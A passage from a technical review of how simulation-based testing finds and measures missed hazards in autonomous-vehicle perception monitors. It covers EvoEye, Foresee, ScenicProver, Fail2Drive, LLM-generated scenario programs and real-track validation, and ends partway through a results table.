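Connecting the alarm to the brakes also made the errors harder to count. After either a false alarm or a correct one that prevents a collision, the record shows that the car braked and did not crash. Rerunning the scene without the monitor would distinguish the two cases. Cluitmans could not do this because braking changed how many random numbers a run used, which changed all the later scenes. A separate random seed for each run would at least restore the starting scene. Recording the alarms without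 acting on them, as the missed-hazard objective does, avoids the problem.

The experiment used exact distances from the simulator, with no camera or perception network. It therefore shows how the loop behaves, including how it can go wrong, but does not measure the error rates of a perception monitor.

### When to stop

The loop also needs a rule for when to stop. One option is to stop when the monitor's error rate on new runs is low enough. Let $\hat p$ be the share of errors in $n$ independent new runs and $p$ the true error rate. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in statistics, gives

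$$
P(p > \hat p + \varepsilon) \le \exp(-2n\varepsilon^2).
$$

To be 95% sure that the true rate is at most 2 percentage points above the measured one, the tester needs 3,745 runs. This is a "probably approximately correct" guarantee. If the tester repeats the check after each of up to 50 rounds and stops at the first success, a lucky success becomes more likely. Dividing the permitted 5% chance of error by 50 corrects for this and raises the requirement to 8,635 runs per check.

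These runs must be random draws from the scenario program. Runs that a search selected because the monitor failed on them would overstate the monitor's error rate, and runs the monitor has already trained on would understate it.

In 2023 the Berkeley group combined several decision trees into an ensemble. According to Cluitmans, the ensemble decides either by majority vote or by choosing the action with the lowest risk. If five trees each erred independently in 10% of cases, the majority would be wrong in only 0.9%. But trees that use the same inputs are unlikely to err independently, just as the five copies of TaxiNet sometimes erred together.

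Skurka, Junges and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Robust Markov Models for Safe Runtime Monitoring*, use a different stopping rule. Junges and his coauthor Torfah had also worked on the taxiing monitor. The team learns a hidden Markov model of the system instead of training a classifier directly. The model specifies the states the system can be in, the probabilities of moving between them, and the observations each state produces. The monitor uses the observations to work out which states are likely and how often they lead to a violation within a given number of steps.

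The model stores each transition probability as an interval. Suppose a rare situation has come up four times in simulation and never led directly to a collision. A simple count would put the probability of that transition at zero. If the interval starts at 1% to 99%, with a weight of two observations, the update rule narrows it to 0.3% to 33%. The monitor uses the highest risk the intervals allow, so it treats the situation as dangerous. If the situation had come up 400 times without leading directly to a collision, the upper end would be 0.5%.

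The intervals also determine when the loop stops. For each test sequence, the program calculates the lowest and highest risk that the model allows. If the average gap between the two is above a threshold, it simulates more runs around the sequences with the widest gaps. The new runs therefore cover the areas where the model's risk estimates are least certain, whether or not the monitor has made an error there.

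Skurka and colleagues prove that the intervals converge to the true probabilities as the number of samples grows without limit. They assume that the model has the same states as the real system, and their proof does not establish how good the monitor is after a given number of runs.

In a test where one robot observes another, an ordinary hidden Markov model underestimated the risk for almost half the sequences, while the interval version almost never did. Choosing runs by the size of the gap helped in some tests but made little difference in a small aircraft-landing test. In a larger version of that test, with 10,760 states, no method came close to the ideal monitor. A version with twice as many states did not finish within 12 hours. All these tests model perception as random noise on an observation, which is far simpler than a network that processes camera images.

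### EvoEye

In *EvoEye*, Cheng, Briand and Xie (2026) apply the loop to Apollo, a complete driving system. They ran it in the CARLA simulator and let it process the simulated sensor data itself. Many earlier tests gave Apollo the true positions of other vehicles, which removed perception errors from the test.

The first scenario is a highway where six other vehicles overtake, cut in or brake suddenly, with 20 parameters setting their positions, speeds and manoeuvres. The second is an intersection without protected turns, where five other vehicles turn or cross in front of the car, with 10 parameters setting their speeds and starting times.

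The monitor is a small neural network with about 25,000 parameters. It reads the messages between Apollo's modules, which contain the detected obstacles, their predicted paths, the car's planned path and the control commands. It uses the last five frames, about a quarter of a second, to calculate a score between 0 and 1 for the risk of a collision within three seconds. The score also covers collisions that perception did not cause, which a perception monitor does not have to catch.

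Cheng and colleagues first trained the monitor on six hours of random simulations. These contained 107 highway runs, 36 with a collision, and 177 intersection runs, 137 with a collision. They then gave the search another six hours to find runs on which the monitor was wrong.

### Searching for the monitor's errors

Each run receives an error score. If $y_i$ is 1 for a frame with a collision in the next three seconds and 0 otherwise, and $\hat y_i$ is the monitor's risk score, the error over a run $x$ with $n$ frames is

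$$
f(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} |\hat y_i - y_i| .
$$

The search picks an earlier run at random, rather than simply taking the one with the highest error, and looks at all the runs with similar parameters, within a radius of 20% of each parameter's range. It adds the mean of their errors, $\mu$, to the standard deviation, $\sigma$. The mean is high in regions where the monitor is generally poor. If small changes to the scene greatly change the monitor's error, the standard deviation is high too, and further errors may lie between the runs tried so far.

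The next scene comes from this neighbourhood with probability

$$
p = \frac{\mu + \sigma}{\max(\mu + \sigma)},
$$

where the maximum covers all earlier runs. Otherwise, the search draws a scene from the whole parameter space. If the neighbourhood scores 0.5 and the highest score is 1.0, half of the new scenes are close to the old one and half come from anywhere.

After every 20 new runs, EvoEye updates the monitor with all the runs collected so far and recalculates all the errors. Regions that the monitor has learned to handle then score lower, so the search spends less time there.

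The error score differs from the missed-hazard objective $g$ in two ways. It counts false alarms as well as misses, and it averages over the whole run. An average highway run in the training data has about 400 frames, of which at most 60 fall in the three seconds before a collision. If the monitor outputs 0 throughout, it misses the collision, yet the error is at most 60/400 = 0.15. A safe run in which the monitor always outputs 0.2 has an error of 0.20, although it would raise no alarm at a threshold of 0.5. The search would therefore rank the safe run above the missed collision. Averaging the errors on safe and unsafe frames separately would give misses more weight.

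The neighbourhood is also very small when there are many parameters. If a neighbour must lie within 20% in every parameter, it covers at most $0.4^{20}$ of the highway scenario's parameter space, or about one part in 100 million. At the start, a run would almost certainly have no neighbour but itself, so the standard deviation would be zero and the choice would depend on that run's own error until the search had added variants of it.

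### Results before and after

Cheng and colleagues compared EvoEye with random sampling and AVFuzzer, giving each method six hours. AVFuzzer uses a genetic algorithm to find dangerous scenes, regardless of whether the monitor detects them. The table gives recall, the share of unsafe frames that trigger an alarm. A frame is unsafe if a collision occurs within the next three seconds. The thresholds are meant to trigger alarms on 5% of safe frames.

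| Monitor | Highway, all unsafe frames | Highway, frames missed at first | Intersection, all unsafe frames | Intersection, frames missed at first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the search | 48.9% | 0% | 64.8% | 0% |
| Retrained with random runs | 42.6% | 13.5% | 69.5% | 38.8% |
| Retrained with AVFuzzer | 39.9% | 12.9% | 65.8% | 30.2% |
| Retrained with EvoEye | 56.4% | 31.2% | 75.0% | 47.9% |

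The top row is 0% by construction, because the columns contain only frames that the original monitor missed. Almost any change to the monitor would catch some of them, so the comparison with random runs is more informative. On the highway, EvoEye caught more than twice as many of these frames as random runs did.

AVFuzzer did worse than random sampling in most columns. Cheng and colleagues argue that a search for collisions may keep returning to regions where the monitor already detects the danger. The crashes it finds are useful for testing Apollo, but retraining the monitor on them improves it little.

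Each search ran three times, but the highway test set contains only 25 collisions, with about 50 unsafe frames each. The increase from 48.9% to 56.4% is about 93 frames, fewer than the number of unsafe frames in two collisions. The intersection result is based on more collisions, 99, and a gain of roughly 460 frames.

Both the error feedback and the neighbourhood rule contributed. Cheng and colleagues measured this with the F1 score, which combines recall with precision, the share of alarms that are correct:

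| Version | Highway F1 | Intersection F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Before the search | 30.1 | 67.8 |
| EvoEye without error feedback | 30.6 | 68.2 |
| EvoEye without the neighbourhood rule | 28.6 | 70.8 |
| Complete EvoEye | 34.4 | 71.5 |

Without the neighbourhood rule, six more hours of simulation left the highway monitor slightly worse than before.

The effect of retraining also depends on the type of monitor. Cheng and colleagues ran the loop with an autoencoder modelled on SelfOracle, which received Apollo's messages instead of sensor data. Its F1 score fell from 7.5 to 6.6 on the highway and rose from 27.2 to 28.7 at the intersection. They had trained the autoencoder only on collision-free frames recorded before the search. Such a monitor learns what normal driving looks like, so it can't use a record of a missed collision as a training example, whereas a classifier can use it as an example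 of danger.

### Where the test runs came from

A monitor trained on a search's results may do well only on the kinds of scene that the search tends to find. EvoEye's main test avoids this problem by using runs from a separate six-hour period of random sampling. The frames that the original monitor missed came from the same runs.

But the training and test runs share the same two scenarios and parameter ranges, so the results do not show whether a monitor trained on highway cut-ins, for example, would recognise danger at a roundabout. Random test runs also contain few rare failures. To find the remaining misses, a tester could run a different search against the final monitor, such as one of VerifAI's samplers with the objective $g$.

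### Forgotten hazards

Neural networks tend to get worse at what they learned earlier when they train only on new examples. Cluitmans retrained each decision tree on all the data partly to prevent this, and EvoEye also keeps the earlier runs. The monitor can still get worse on some of those runs, because the new examples shift the boundary between safe and dangerous.

Cheng and colleagues do not report how many hazards the monitor stopped detecting after retraining, but their highway figures suggest that it lost about one in six of the unsafe frames it had caught before. The original monitor caught 48.9% of the unsafe frames and missed 51.1%. The retrained monitor caught 31.2% of the missed frames, or 15.9% of all unsafe frames. It caught 56.4% in total, so the other 40.5 percentage points came from frames that the original monitor had also caught. That is 8.4 points less than the original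 monitor's 48.9%.

The same calculation for the intersection gives a loss of about one in ten frames. Retraining with random runs lost more, about 27% on the highway and 14% at the intersection. These estimates assume that each monitor used the same threshold on both sets of frames, and they combine averages from three repetitions. A lost frame does not necessarily mean a missed hazard, since an earlier frame in the same run may still trigger the alarm.

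A simple, direct test would be to keep every hazard that any version of the monitor has caught and replay them all after each update. This would show which hazards the updated monitor misses that an earlier version caught, even if overall recall has improved.

### False alarms

More alarms on unsafe frames are less impressive if the monitor also raises more on safe ones. Cheng and colleagues chose the thresholds on separate validation runs, for false-positive rates of 5% and 1%. The rates on the test runs differ from these targets. They follow approximately from the published precision, recall and numbers of frames:

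| Target rate | Highway, before | Highway, after | Intersection, before | Intersection, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 7.0% | 6.8% | 4.8% | 6.2% |
| 1% | 1.9% | 1.9% | 0.7% | 1.6% |

On the highway, recall improved without more false alarms. At the intersection, the stricter setting raised recall from 25.2% to 48.4%, but false alarms more than doubled. Part of that gain comes from the monitor raising more alarms overall. The monitor retrained with random runs reached 42.0% recall at about the same false-positive rate, 1.6%, so EvoEye's search accounts for about 6 percentage points of the gain.

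The retrained monitor did get better at telling safe frames from unsafe ones. Given one safe and one unsafe frame from the intersection, it ranked the unsafe frame as riskier 94.3% of the time, compared with 91.8% for the original monitor.

Even a low false-alarm rate per frame can make a monitor unusable over a whole run. In the 5% setting, the original monitor raised an alarm in all 25 highway runs that ended in a collision. Its precision for whole runs was only 37.3%, so it also raised an alarm in about 42 of the 50 safe runs. Requiring three consecutive frames above the threshold reduced the number of safe runs with alarms to about 39. Adding the stricter threshold reduced it to about 19, but the monitor then caught only 16 of the 25 collisions. If each alarm stopped the car, it would stop needlessly in many safe runs in all these settings.

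With so many alarms, some of the detections may be coincidences. The median warning on the highway came 4.2 seconds before the collision, but the training labels mark frames as unsafe only in the last three seconds, so at least half of the warnings began on frames labelled safe. Some of these may be early signs of the crash, and others may be false alarms that happened to precede it. Cheng and colleagues make the same criticism of a rule-based baseline, whose alarms in three collision runs all fell on safe frames.

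At the intersection, the median warning came 2.8 seconds before the collision, compared with 1.1 seconds for a simple rule based on the time to collision. Cheng and colleagues scored the alarms on recorded runs, so it is unclear how many collisions a fallback would have prevented. They report results for whole runs only for the original monitor, and give frame-level results for the retrained one.

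### Conditions that the search did not vary

All of EvoEye's search parameters describe traffic. Neither scenario varies the weather or the light, which caused many of the perception failures in the taxiing studies, so the search can't find misses with those causes. CARLA can vary the weather, so a tester could add weather parameters, but this would make the search space even larger.

The monitor can also miss hazards because it receives Apollo's list of detected obstacles and no camera images. If Apollo never detects a vehicle, that vehicle is missing from the monitor's inputs too, and retraining on the resulting crash cannot add it. The monitor may still catch the hazard if Apollo detects the vehicle intermittently or if other cars on the list react to it. The planning and control messages add information about how the car behaves, and they improved the results, particularly at the intersection.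 But Apollo plans around the obstacles it has detected, so its plan would also look normal when it misses a vehicle.

Cheng and colleagues kept Apollo's perception active to make the test more realistic, but they did not separate perception failures from bad planning or from crashes that no driver could have avoided. A tester could check whether perception caused each collision the monitor missed by rerunning it with the true positions, as in the taxiing study.

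### Foresee

A monitor's risk score can also guide a search for failures of the car itself. Naziri and Stocco's tool, Foresee, starts with simulations in which the car did not crash and looks for near misses that a small change could turn into crashes.

The forecaster uses the recorded positions and movements of the car and other road users to find those that came close to the car and crossed its path or nearly did. For those that only nearly crossed, the forecaster slightly varies the car's speed and turning rate to check whether the gap would have become dangerously small. It then ranks the riskiest moments.

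Foresee cuts out a short scene around each top-ranked moment and changes one nearby road user. It either replaces a vehicle with another model, which may be faster or larger, or changes the vehicle's steering angle. The simulator then runs only this short scene. In Naziri and Stocco's example, a slow vehicle passes safely in the original run, but a faster one hits the car in the new run.

Foresee was tested in CARLA, with 34,416 simulations and more than 609 failures in total. It found up to 6.74% additional failures by following up near misses. That was 38% more than a version that used SelfOracle's score to choose which moments to follow up, and 129% more than a version that chose them at random. Foresee also found collisions 1.42 times as fast as the SelfOracle version and 2.49 times as fast as the random one.

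These figures measure how useful the forecaster is for choosing tests, not how many hazards it misses. If it ranks a dangerous moment too low, Foresee never builds a scene from that moment, and the mistake goes undetected. EvoEye would give the same moment a high error if the run ended in a collision. The comparison with SelfOracle has the same limitation, because a score that picks good starting points for a search may still raise its alarms too late on the road.

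Foresee's short scenes could still reduce the computation needed to search for missed hazards. A tester could start from a hazard that the monitor caught in time and vary only the last few seconds until the alarm disappears but the crash remains. Foresee saves only the location, direction and model of each road user, and the short scene would have to restore more than that. Otherwise, a monitor that uses several past frames would start without them, and its alarm could come late only because the tester had cut off the frames that would have triggered it.

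## What a simulation campaign covers, and what it shows when it finds no miss

Retraining removes missed hazards that a search has found, and eventually the search may find no more. This may mean that the monitor is good, that the search was too weak to find the remaining misses, or that the scenario program leaves out the conditions in which the monitor fails. Random testing and partial proofs can make up for a weak search, but they apply only to the conditions in the program.

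### Three different claims

One counterexample proves that the monitor can miss a hazard, at least in simulation. A tester can claim that misses are rare only after stating how often each condition occurs, as a Scenic program does, and drawing independent random runs from that distribution. Claiming that no miss exists requires a proof that covers every possible run. Lin and colleagues proved a result of this kind for the taxiing aircraft, but only for perception errors within fixed bounds.

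Of the three claims, falsification can support only the claim that a miss exists. If it finds no miss, it supports none of them, because nobody knows how likely the search was to find a miss that was there. A tester can get a rough idea by planting misses, for example by switching off the alarm whenever the simulated sun is between 8 and 10 degrees above the horizon. If the search finds only 2 of 10 planted misses, its failure to find real ones is little evidence that none exist. Finding all 10 would be more reassuring, though planted misses may be easier to find than real ones.

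### How many random runs are enough

If missed hazards make up a share $q$ of the scenes, $n$ independent random runs include at least one of them with probability

$$
1 - (1-q)^n .
$$

When $q$ is 0.1%, a campaign of 500 runs has a 39% chance of finding a miss, so it is more likely to overlook such a region than to find it. With 3,000 runs, the chance of finding a miss rises to 95%.

If $n$ runs contain no miss, the 95% upper bound on the share of runs with a miss is $1 - 0.05^{1/n}$, or roughly $3/n$. For 500 runs, that is 0.6%.

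This low figure is weak evidence about the monitor if most of the runs were safe. If only 10 of the 500 runs contained a hazard, the monitor had only 10 opportunities to miss one. With no misses, the 95% upper bound on its miss rate per hazard is $1 - 0.05^{1/10}$, or 26%. A monitor that misses one hazard in four would still pass this test about once in 18 attempts.

The next table shows how slowly the bound falls if 2% of runs contain a hazard and each run takes a minute:

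| Hazards, none missed | Upper bound on miss rate per hazard | Runs | Time on one simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 500 | 8 hours |
| 30 | 9.5% | 1,500 | 25 hours |
| 100 | 3.0% | 5,000 | 3.5 days |
| 299 | 1.0% | 14,950 | 10 days |

A tester can collect hazards faster by narrowing the program to dangerous situations, for example by requiring the pedestrian to step out at short range. The bound then applies only to those situations. It also limits only the average miss rate across all kinds of hazard. If 290 of the 299 hazards involve fog and 9 involve a low sun, the campaign tests the monitor mostly in fog and provides very little evidence about how it handles a low sun.

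### Why runs from an active sampler do not count

Runs from an active sampler are neither independent nor distributed as the scenario program specifies. Treating them as independent samples from that distribution can badly understate the miss rate.

The cross-entropy search on the retrained TaxiNet, for example, ended with about 1% of its probability on a stretch that makes up 70% of the runway. If a tester drew 3,000 runs from that final distribution and found no miss, the formula for random runs would give an upper bound of 0.1% on the miss rate. But only about 30 of those runs would start on that stretch, and 30 runs without a miss are compatible with a miss rate of up to 9.5% there, which would be 6.7% over the whole runway.

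If the sampler's probabilities are known, a tester can correct for them by weighting each run by the scene's probability under the program divided by its probability under the sampler. On the neglected stretch the weight would be 70, so a single miss there would count as much as 70 ordinary runs and the estimate would vary widely. It's simpler to split the budget between an active search and random runs whose number the tester fixes beforehand. The random runs give the bound, and the search may find misses they are unlikely to hit.

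### Replacing some of the runs with proofs

Random testing runs some simulations under conditions in which an engineer could prove that the system works. *ScenicProver* (Vin, Horowitz and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that lets such proofs replace simulated runs. The tool produces an assurance case, a structured argument that a system meets its requirement, with evidence for each step.

The tester divides the system into components and writes a contract for each, with assumptions and a guarantee that must hold whenever the assumptions do. In one of the two case studies, a car with automatic emergency braking follows another car and must stay more than 5 metres behind it. The car measures the distance with a radar, a laser and a camera, and uses the median of the three readings. The radar's contract guarantees an error of at most 0.1 metres if the car in front is at least 1.8 metres wide.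 The laser's contract guarantees the same if there is no rain or snow, and the camera has no guarantee.

ScenicProver accepts three kinds of evidence for a contract. Random simulated runs give a lower bound on the probability that the contract holds. A proof in Lean, a language for machine-checked mathematics, shows that the contract always holds. The tester can also assume a contract, for example because a manufacturer vouches for it.

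For a wide car in dry weather, the proof is short. If the radar and the laser are both within 0.1 metres of the true distance, the median is too, whatever the camera reports. These conditions cover 35% of the scenes in the program. ScenicProver still draws scenes at random, but it counts each scene that meets the conditions as a pass without simulating it. If proofs cover a share $a$ of the scenes and tests show that the contract holds with probability at least $p$ in the rest, then overall

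$$
P(\text{contract holds}) \ge a + (1-a)\,p .
$$

When the contracts of several components must all hold at once, the tool adds up their maximum failure rates. In the braking example, the perception contract holds in at least 95.59% of cases, and Vin and colleagues assume that the brakes respond as specified in at least 99%. The maximum failure rates, 4.41% and 1%, add up to 5.41%, so the car keeps its distance in at least 94.59% of cases.

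They compared this method with testing each system as a whole, for eight hours each:

| System and method | Valid runs simulated | Passes counted without simulation | Violations | Guaranteed minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Braking, tested whole | 3,594 | 0 | 220 | 91.55% |
| Braking, with sensor guarantees | 3,643 | 1,876 | 197 | 94.59% |
| Drone, tested whole | 1,752 | 0 | 0 | 99.61% |
| Drone, with sensor guarantees | 1,738 | 1,980 | 0 | 99.81% |

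The drone flies along a wall in wind. It has to stay at least 1 metre from the wall and the floor, and move closer when it is too far from either. Its sensor guarantees hold when satellite reception is good and the wind is light. Together with limits on how the drone responds to commands in wind, these conditions cover 53% of the scenes. The drone never failed in simulation, so the entire gain comes from the proof more than doubling the number of scenes for the same computing time. This lowered the upper bound on the failure rate from 0.39% to 0.19%. The confidence level is 99.9% for the drone and 99.8% for the braking system.

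The braking result is harder to interpret. According to the published assurance cases, even the version "tested whole" uses the proofs for the controller and the assumed 99% for the brakes, and lacks only the sensor guarantees. In that version's campaign, 6.1% of the runs violated the perception contract, compared with 5.4% in the other campaign, which simulated only scenes outside the guarantees. If the guarantees held, a third of the scenes in the first campaign could not have failed, and its rate should have been about 3.6%.

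The gap is too large to be due to chance. The simulated sensors may sometimes have broken the guarantees that the proof assumes, or the two campaigns may have differed in some other way. If the guarantees failed, the higher minimum for braking is wrong, because the tool counted 1,876 scenes as passes and some of them would have failed. A few hundred random runs inside the supposedly safe conditions would check such an assumption and take little computation.

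### What the guarantees leave out

Vin and colleagues model each sensor as the true value plus an error, and neither case study uses a perception network that processes images. The radar sometimes overestimates the distance, more often for narrow cars. The laser sometimes underestimates it in rain or snow, and the camera's error is a small amount of random noise. The guarantees for the radar and laser stand in for untested manufacturers' specifications. The results apply to the simulated system, and the paper leaves the gap between simulation and reality to future work.

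Neither system contains a perception monitor, though a tester could write a contract for one, such as "if the distance error exceeds 0.1 metres, an alarm follows within half a second". Proving that a learned monitor meets this contract would be difficult, though it would be easier for a rule-based monitor that compares two sensors.

Writing proofs is getting easier. The proofs for the braking system took significant time to write by hand, whereas Claude Code, an AI programming tool, wrote those for the drone in a few minutes. Users don't have to trust the AI tool, because ScenicProver generates the statements to be proved from the contracts and Lean checks each proof. However, a correct proof is still useless if it relies on a wrong assumption.

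All these probabilities also depend on the weights in the scenario program. In the runway program, for example, it rains in a third of the scenes. If a monitor misses hazards in 3% of rainy runs and in no dry ones, its miss rate under that program is 1%. The rate would be 0.15% at an airport where it rains 5% of the time and 1.8% at one where it rains 60% of the time.

### Measuring coverage

Coverage measures how much of some space the tests have visited. For neural networks, an early measure was the share of neurons that the test images activate. Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026), in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, consider this weak evidence of system safety. They cite earlier work in which activating more neurons did not necessarily reveal more faults. For example, an image of an empty road at dusk may activate many new neurons without testing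 whether the car brakes for people.

Zheng and colleagues propose measuring coverage by the objects in a scene, their relations and how these change, along with known hazards and rule violations. They also want more tests near the limits of contracts, where a system passes from normal to degraded operation. Such tests could help set a monitor's alarm threshold, although they stress that a threshold chosen this way carries no formal guarantee. Their paper is a research agenda and does not measure whether this kind of coverage finds more faults.

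Semantic features make such a measure easy to calculate, but the number of combinations grows quickly. Suppose a program has ten features with five equally likely values each. About 250 random runs have at least a 95% chance of including every pair of values. A tester could then report complete pairwise coverage. But if a miss requires four particular values together, such as low sun, a wet road, dark clothing and a pedestrian coming from the left, 250 runs have only a 33% chance of including that combination. Covering all combinations would take at least 9.8 million runs.

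For a perception monitor, the number of hazards in each region is more informative than the number of runs. Most coverage measures count a region with 50 safe runs as covered, even though the monitor had no hazard to detect there.

Coverage measures of this kind reflect only the features that the program includes. If the program doesn't include skid marks, coverage can reach 100% even if the monitor misses every hazard they cause.

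### Situations that nobody trained for

*Fail2Drive* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2026) adds 17 new types of scenario to CARLA to test how driving systems cope with situations missing from the usual simulations, such as animals crossing the road, unfamiliar obstacles and a wall with a picture of a road on it. The benchmark has 100 pairs of routes. Both routes in a pair have the same location and traffic, but only one contains the unfamiliar element, so a drop in performance between them points to that element as the cause.

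In tests of seven learned driving models, success rates were on average 22.8% lower on the new routes than on the ordinary ones. TransFuser++, which uses cameras and a laser scanner, had the highest success rate on the new routes, at 61.1%, down from 78.5% on the ordinary ones. A rule-based driver that knows the true positions of all objects completed 95.3% of the new routes, so most of them are solvable.

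Some of the failures are clear perception hazards. All four models that Gerstenecker and colleagues examined closely failed at the picture wall. One of them, SimLingo, adjusted its path to the road in the picture and identified a car there. TransFuser++ drove into other unfamiliar obstacles because it drew no box around them, although they were plainly visible in its laser data. When animals replaced pedestrians, the detectors of TransFuser++ and another model, HiP-AD, responded better to deer and zebras, which have long legs, than to pigs and crocodiles.

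Other failures were not caused by perception errors. PlanT 2.0 receives the true positions of objects from the simulator, yet its success rate dropped from 85% to 58%. On a completely blocked road, TransFuser++ correctly detected a vehicle ahead but still planned to drive at full speed. If a perception monitor raises no alarm in these cases, that should not count as a miss.

Fail2Drive did not test monitors, but its pairs of ordinary and altered routes would be suitable for testing them. The ordinary routes would mainly reveal false alarms, while the altered routes would mainly reveal missed hazards. A monitor that compares the laser data with the detector's boxes might catch the unfamiliar obstacles. It is less clear whether an out-of-distribution score would flag the picture wall, since the picture shows an ordinary road.

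In a conventional campaign, a tester could run thousands of random scenes with CARLA's standard obstacles and obtain a low bound on the failure rate, because none of the new objects would appear. Testers often have to modify the simulator before they can add such objects to the scenario program. Gerstenecker and colleagues had to build a version of CARLA with 17 animated animals, the picture walls and altered stop signs.

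Their list of 17 types also has gaps, because it includes only types that somebody thought of. They acknowledge that testing can never fully resolve the problem of rare situations. The success rates also don't estimate how often a system would fail on real roads, because the routes don't reflect how often drivers meet hazards such as a crocodile or a painted wall.

### Scenario programs from crash reports

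Crash reports describe situations testers might not think of, and language models can turn them into scenario programs. Elmaaroufi, Shankar and colleagues (2024) describe such a system, now known as ScenicNL, in *Generating Probabilistic Scenario Programs from Natural Language*. They collected more than 500 autonomous-vehicle collision reports from the California Department of Motor Vehicles.

The language model first simulates a debate among three crash experts about which objects matter. It then lists the details missing from the report, and the simulated experts give each one a value or a probability distribution. For example, the program can draw a cyclist's missing speed from a bell curve. Finally, the model writes the program in parts and corrects them using error messages from the Scenic compiler. This takes about two minutes per report.

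Up to 90% of the programs had correct syntax, which was a good result when fewer than 30 Scenic programs were publicly available as examples. But a program with correct syntax may still not match the report, for example by placing the cyclist on the wrong side of the car.

Gao, Miao and colleagues (2026) measured both in *Chat2Scenic*, using 123 scenario descriptions from United Nations vehicle regulations, the US road safety regulator and CARLA's test suite. Their system writes a program piece by piece, looking up similar code for each piece. With the Gemini 3 Flash model, 76.4% of the programs ran in the simulator, compared with 30.1% and 16.3% for two earlier methods using the same model. Human evaluators then compared the running scenarios with the descriptions. Multiplying the average agreement by the share of programs that ran gives an overall accuracy of 58.2%.

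Agreement was lowest for the objects in the scene and their behaviour, at 58%, compared with 91% for the road layout. This matters for testing a monitor because the movements of a pedestrian or another car often determine whether a perception error becomes a hazard.

Gaps in the text are harder to notice. If a description does not mention the weather, Chat2Scenic sets it to clear noon. The resulting program still matches the description, so the accuracy score does not drop, but a search based on it will never include fog or a low sun.

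In *An LLM-driven Scenario Generation Pipeline Using an Extended Scenic DSL*, Safa, Jiang and Zheng (2026) generate scenarios from crash sketches as well as text. Their language model fills in a structured form, which a fixed template converts into Scenic. The model extracted the weather and road layout correctly in every case they checked, and the vehicles' movements in 98%. They then ran 2,000 variations with Autoware, an open-source driving system, and these consistently triggered the intended traffic violations.

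These figures show that the method reproduces known crashes well, but not that it finds new causes of perception failure. The template sets every daytime crash to 12:00 and every night-time crash to 22:00, so no variation will have the sun near the horizon, even if low sun blinded the original driver. The form also lists only cars and trucks as road users, although the instructions let the model add other elements if nothing on the list fits.

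Crash reports are also incomplete. They may record the weather, but not what the car's detector picked up or whether its monitor was about to raise an alarm. Some of the California reports describe another driver rear-ending a stationary autonomous car, and such crashes provide little information about the car's perception.

A program written from a report therefore works better as a starting point than as a finished test. *LeGEND* (2024) uses language models to turn an accident report into a general scenario, then searches the scenario's parameters for critical cases. Zheng and colleagues likewise recommend treating everything a language model generates as a candidate that other tools must check.

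For a perception monitor, a tester should also replace the defaults with ranges, especially for time of day, weather and the appearance of road users. This takes little work compared with writing the program by hand. Chang and colleagues needed about 30 seconds per program with Gemini 2.5 Flash. The language model could also suggest features that neither the report nor the tester mentioned, as ScenicNL does when it prompts for missing details. Some suggestions would be useless, and others would require objects or effects that the simulator can't yet draw.

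## Whether simulated failures recur on real vehicles

Even a complete scenario program gives results only for a simulated vehicle, so researchers have to repeat the same situations outside the simulator to check whether the results hold for a real one. They have done this with a full-size car on a test track and with model cars indoors, mainly comparing how the vehicle drove. Tests of monitors both in and outside the simulator are rarer and harder to compare.

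### Spurious misses and hidden misses

The reality gap can produce two errors. A spurious miss is a missed hazard that occurs in simulation but not in the corresponding real situation. For example, badly rendered rain might make a detector fail even though it works well in real rain. A spurious miss wastes engineering time, and a team may retrain its monitor to fix a problem that does not exist in reality. A hidden miss is a missed hazard that occurs in reality, while the simulation of the same situation shows a safe run or a timely alarm. It is more dangerous because the test gives engineers no reason to look for it.

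Repeating only the simulated misses on a real vehicle shows how many of them are spurious, but not how many real misses simulation failed to find, because those are among the situations where simulation showed no miss. Suppose that simulation finds 20 misses in 1,000 situations and 15 of them recur on a track. The other 980 situations might contain no real misses, or 49. The recurrence rate is 75% either way, but if there are 49, simulation found only 15 of the 64 real misses.

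Zhan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SimVerity*, call the missing quantity the false clearance risk:

$$
\text{FCR} = P(\text{fails in reality} \mid \text{passes in simulation}).
$$

Estimating how often simulation misses real failures requires real-world runs of cases that passed in simulation. Zhan and colleagues did this for AI agents that control smart homes. Their simulator passed all 240 trials with lights, but a camera recorded 42 failures that lasted less than a second. In a pilot test, the agent switched a light off and checked it a tenth of a second later. The simulator passed all five of these trials, although the real light was still on each time. The simulator's results were correct once the light had time to settle. Late alarms are a similar problem because they also depend on exact timing.

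Using more simulators mainly helps filter out spurious failures. Sorokin, Biagiola and Stocco (2025), in *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing*, keep only failures that occur in all three of their simulators, assuming that these are real defects. This method cannot find a real failure that occurs in none of the three. When Zhan and colleagues added a second simulator, its results matched those of the first on every case that both could run, including those in which both were wrong.

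### A hesitating pedestrian on a test track

In *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (2020), Fremont, Kim and colleagues used Scenic and VerifAI to choose tests for a real car. They worked at GoMentum Station, a test site in Concord, California, and used laser scans and photographs to build a digital copy of its streets for the LGSVL driving simulator. Both the simulated car and the real one ran Apollo.

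In their scenario, the car turns right at an intersection while a pedestrian starts to cross the road, stops partway and then walks on. The Scenic program varied how long the pedestrian waited before setting off, how far they walked before stopping, and how long they hesitated. The centre of the car had to stay more than 2.5 metres from the centre of the pedestrian. The front bumper is 2.1 metres from the car's centre, so a pedestrian directly ahead could be little more than 0.4 metres from the bumper, measured from the pedestrian's centre.

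VerifAI simulated 1,294 cases, of which about 2% violated the requirement. Fremont and colleagues plotted the robustness values and picked seven cases to test on the track. Two were unsafe, three were safe but close to unsafe cases, and two were safe and surrounded only by safe cases. The team left out other unsafe cases with long waiting times because the track equipment could not easily reproduce them.

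The real car was a Lincoln MKZ with a laser scanner and cameras. A motorised platform pulled a pedestrian dummy across the road, and an operator started it by hand when a countdown ended. It took about eight people half a day to set up the equipment and another half day for around 25 runs. They repeated each case two to five times:

| Result in simulation | Cases | Track runs | Runs that violated the requirement |
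|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 2 | 8 | 5 |
| Safe, close to unsafe cases | 3 | 10 | 1 |
| Safe, surrounded by safe cases | 2 | 5 | 0 |

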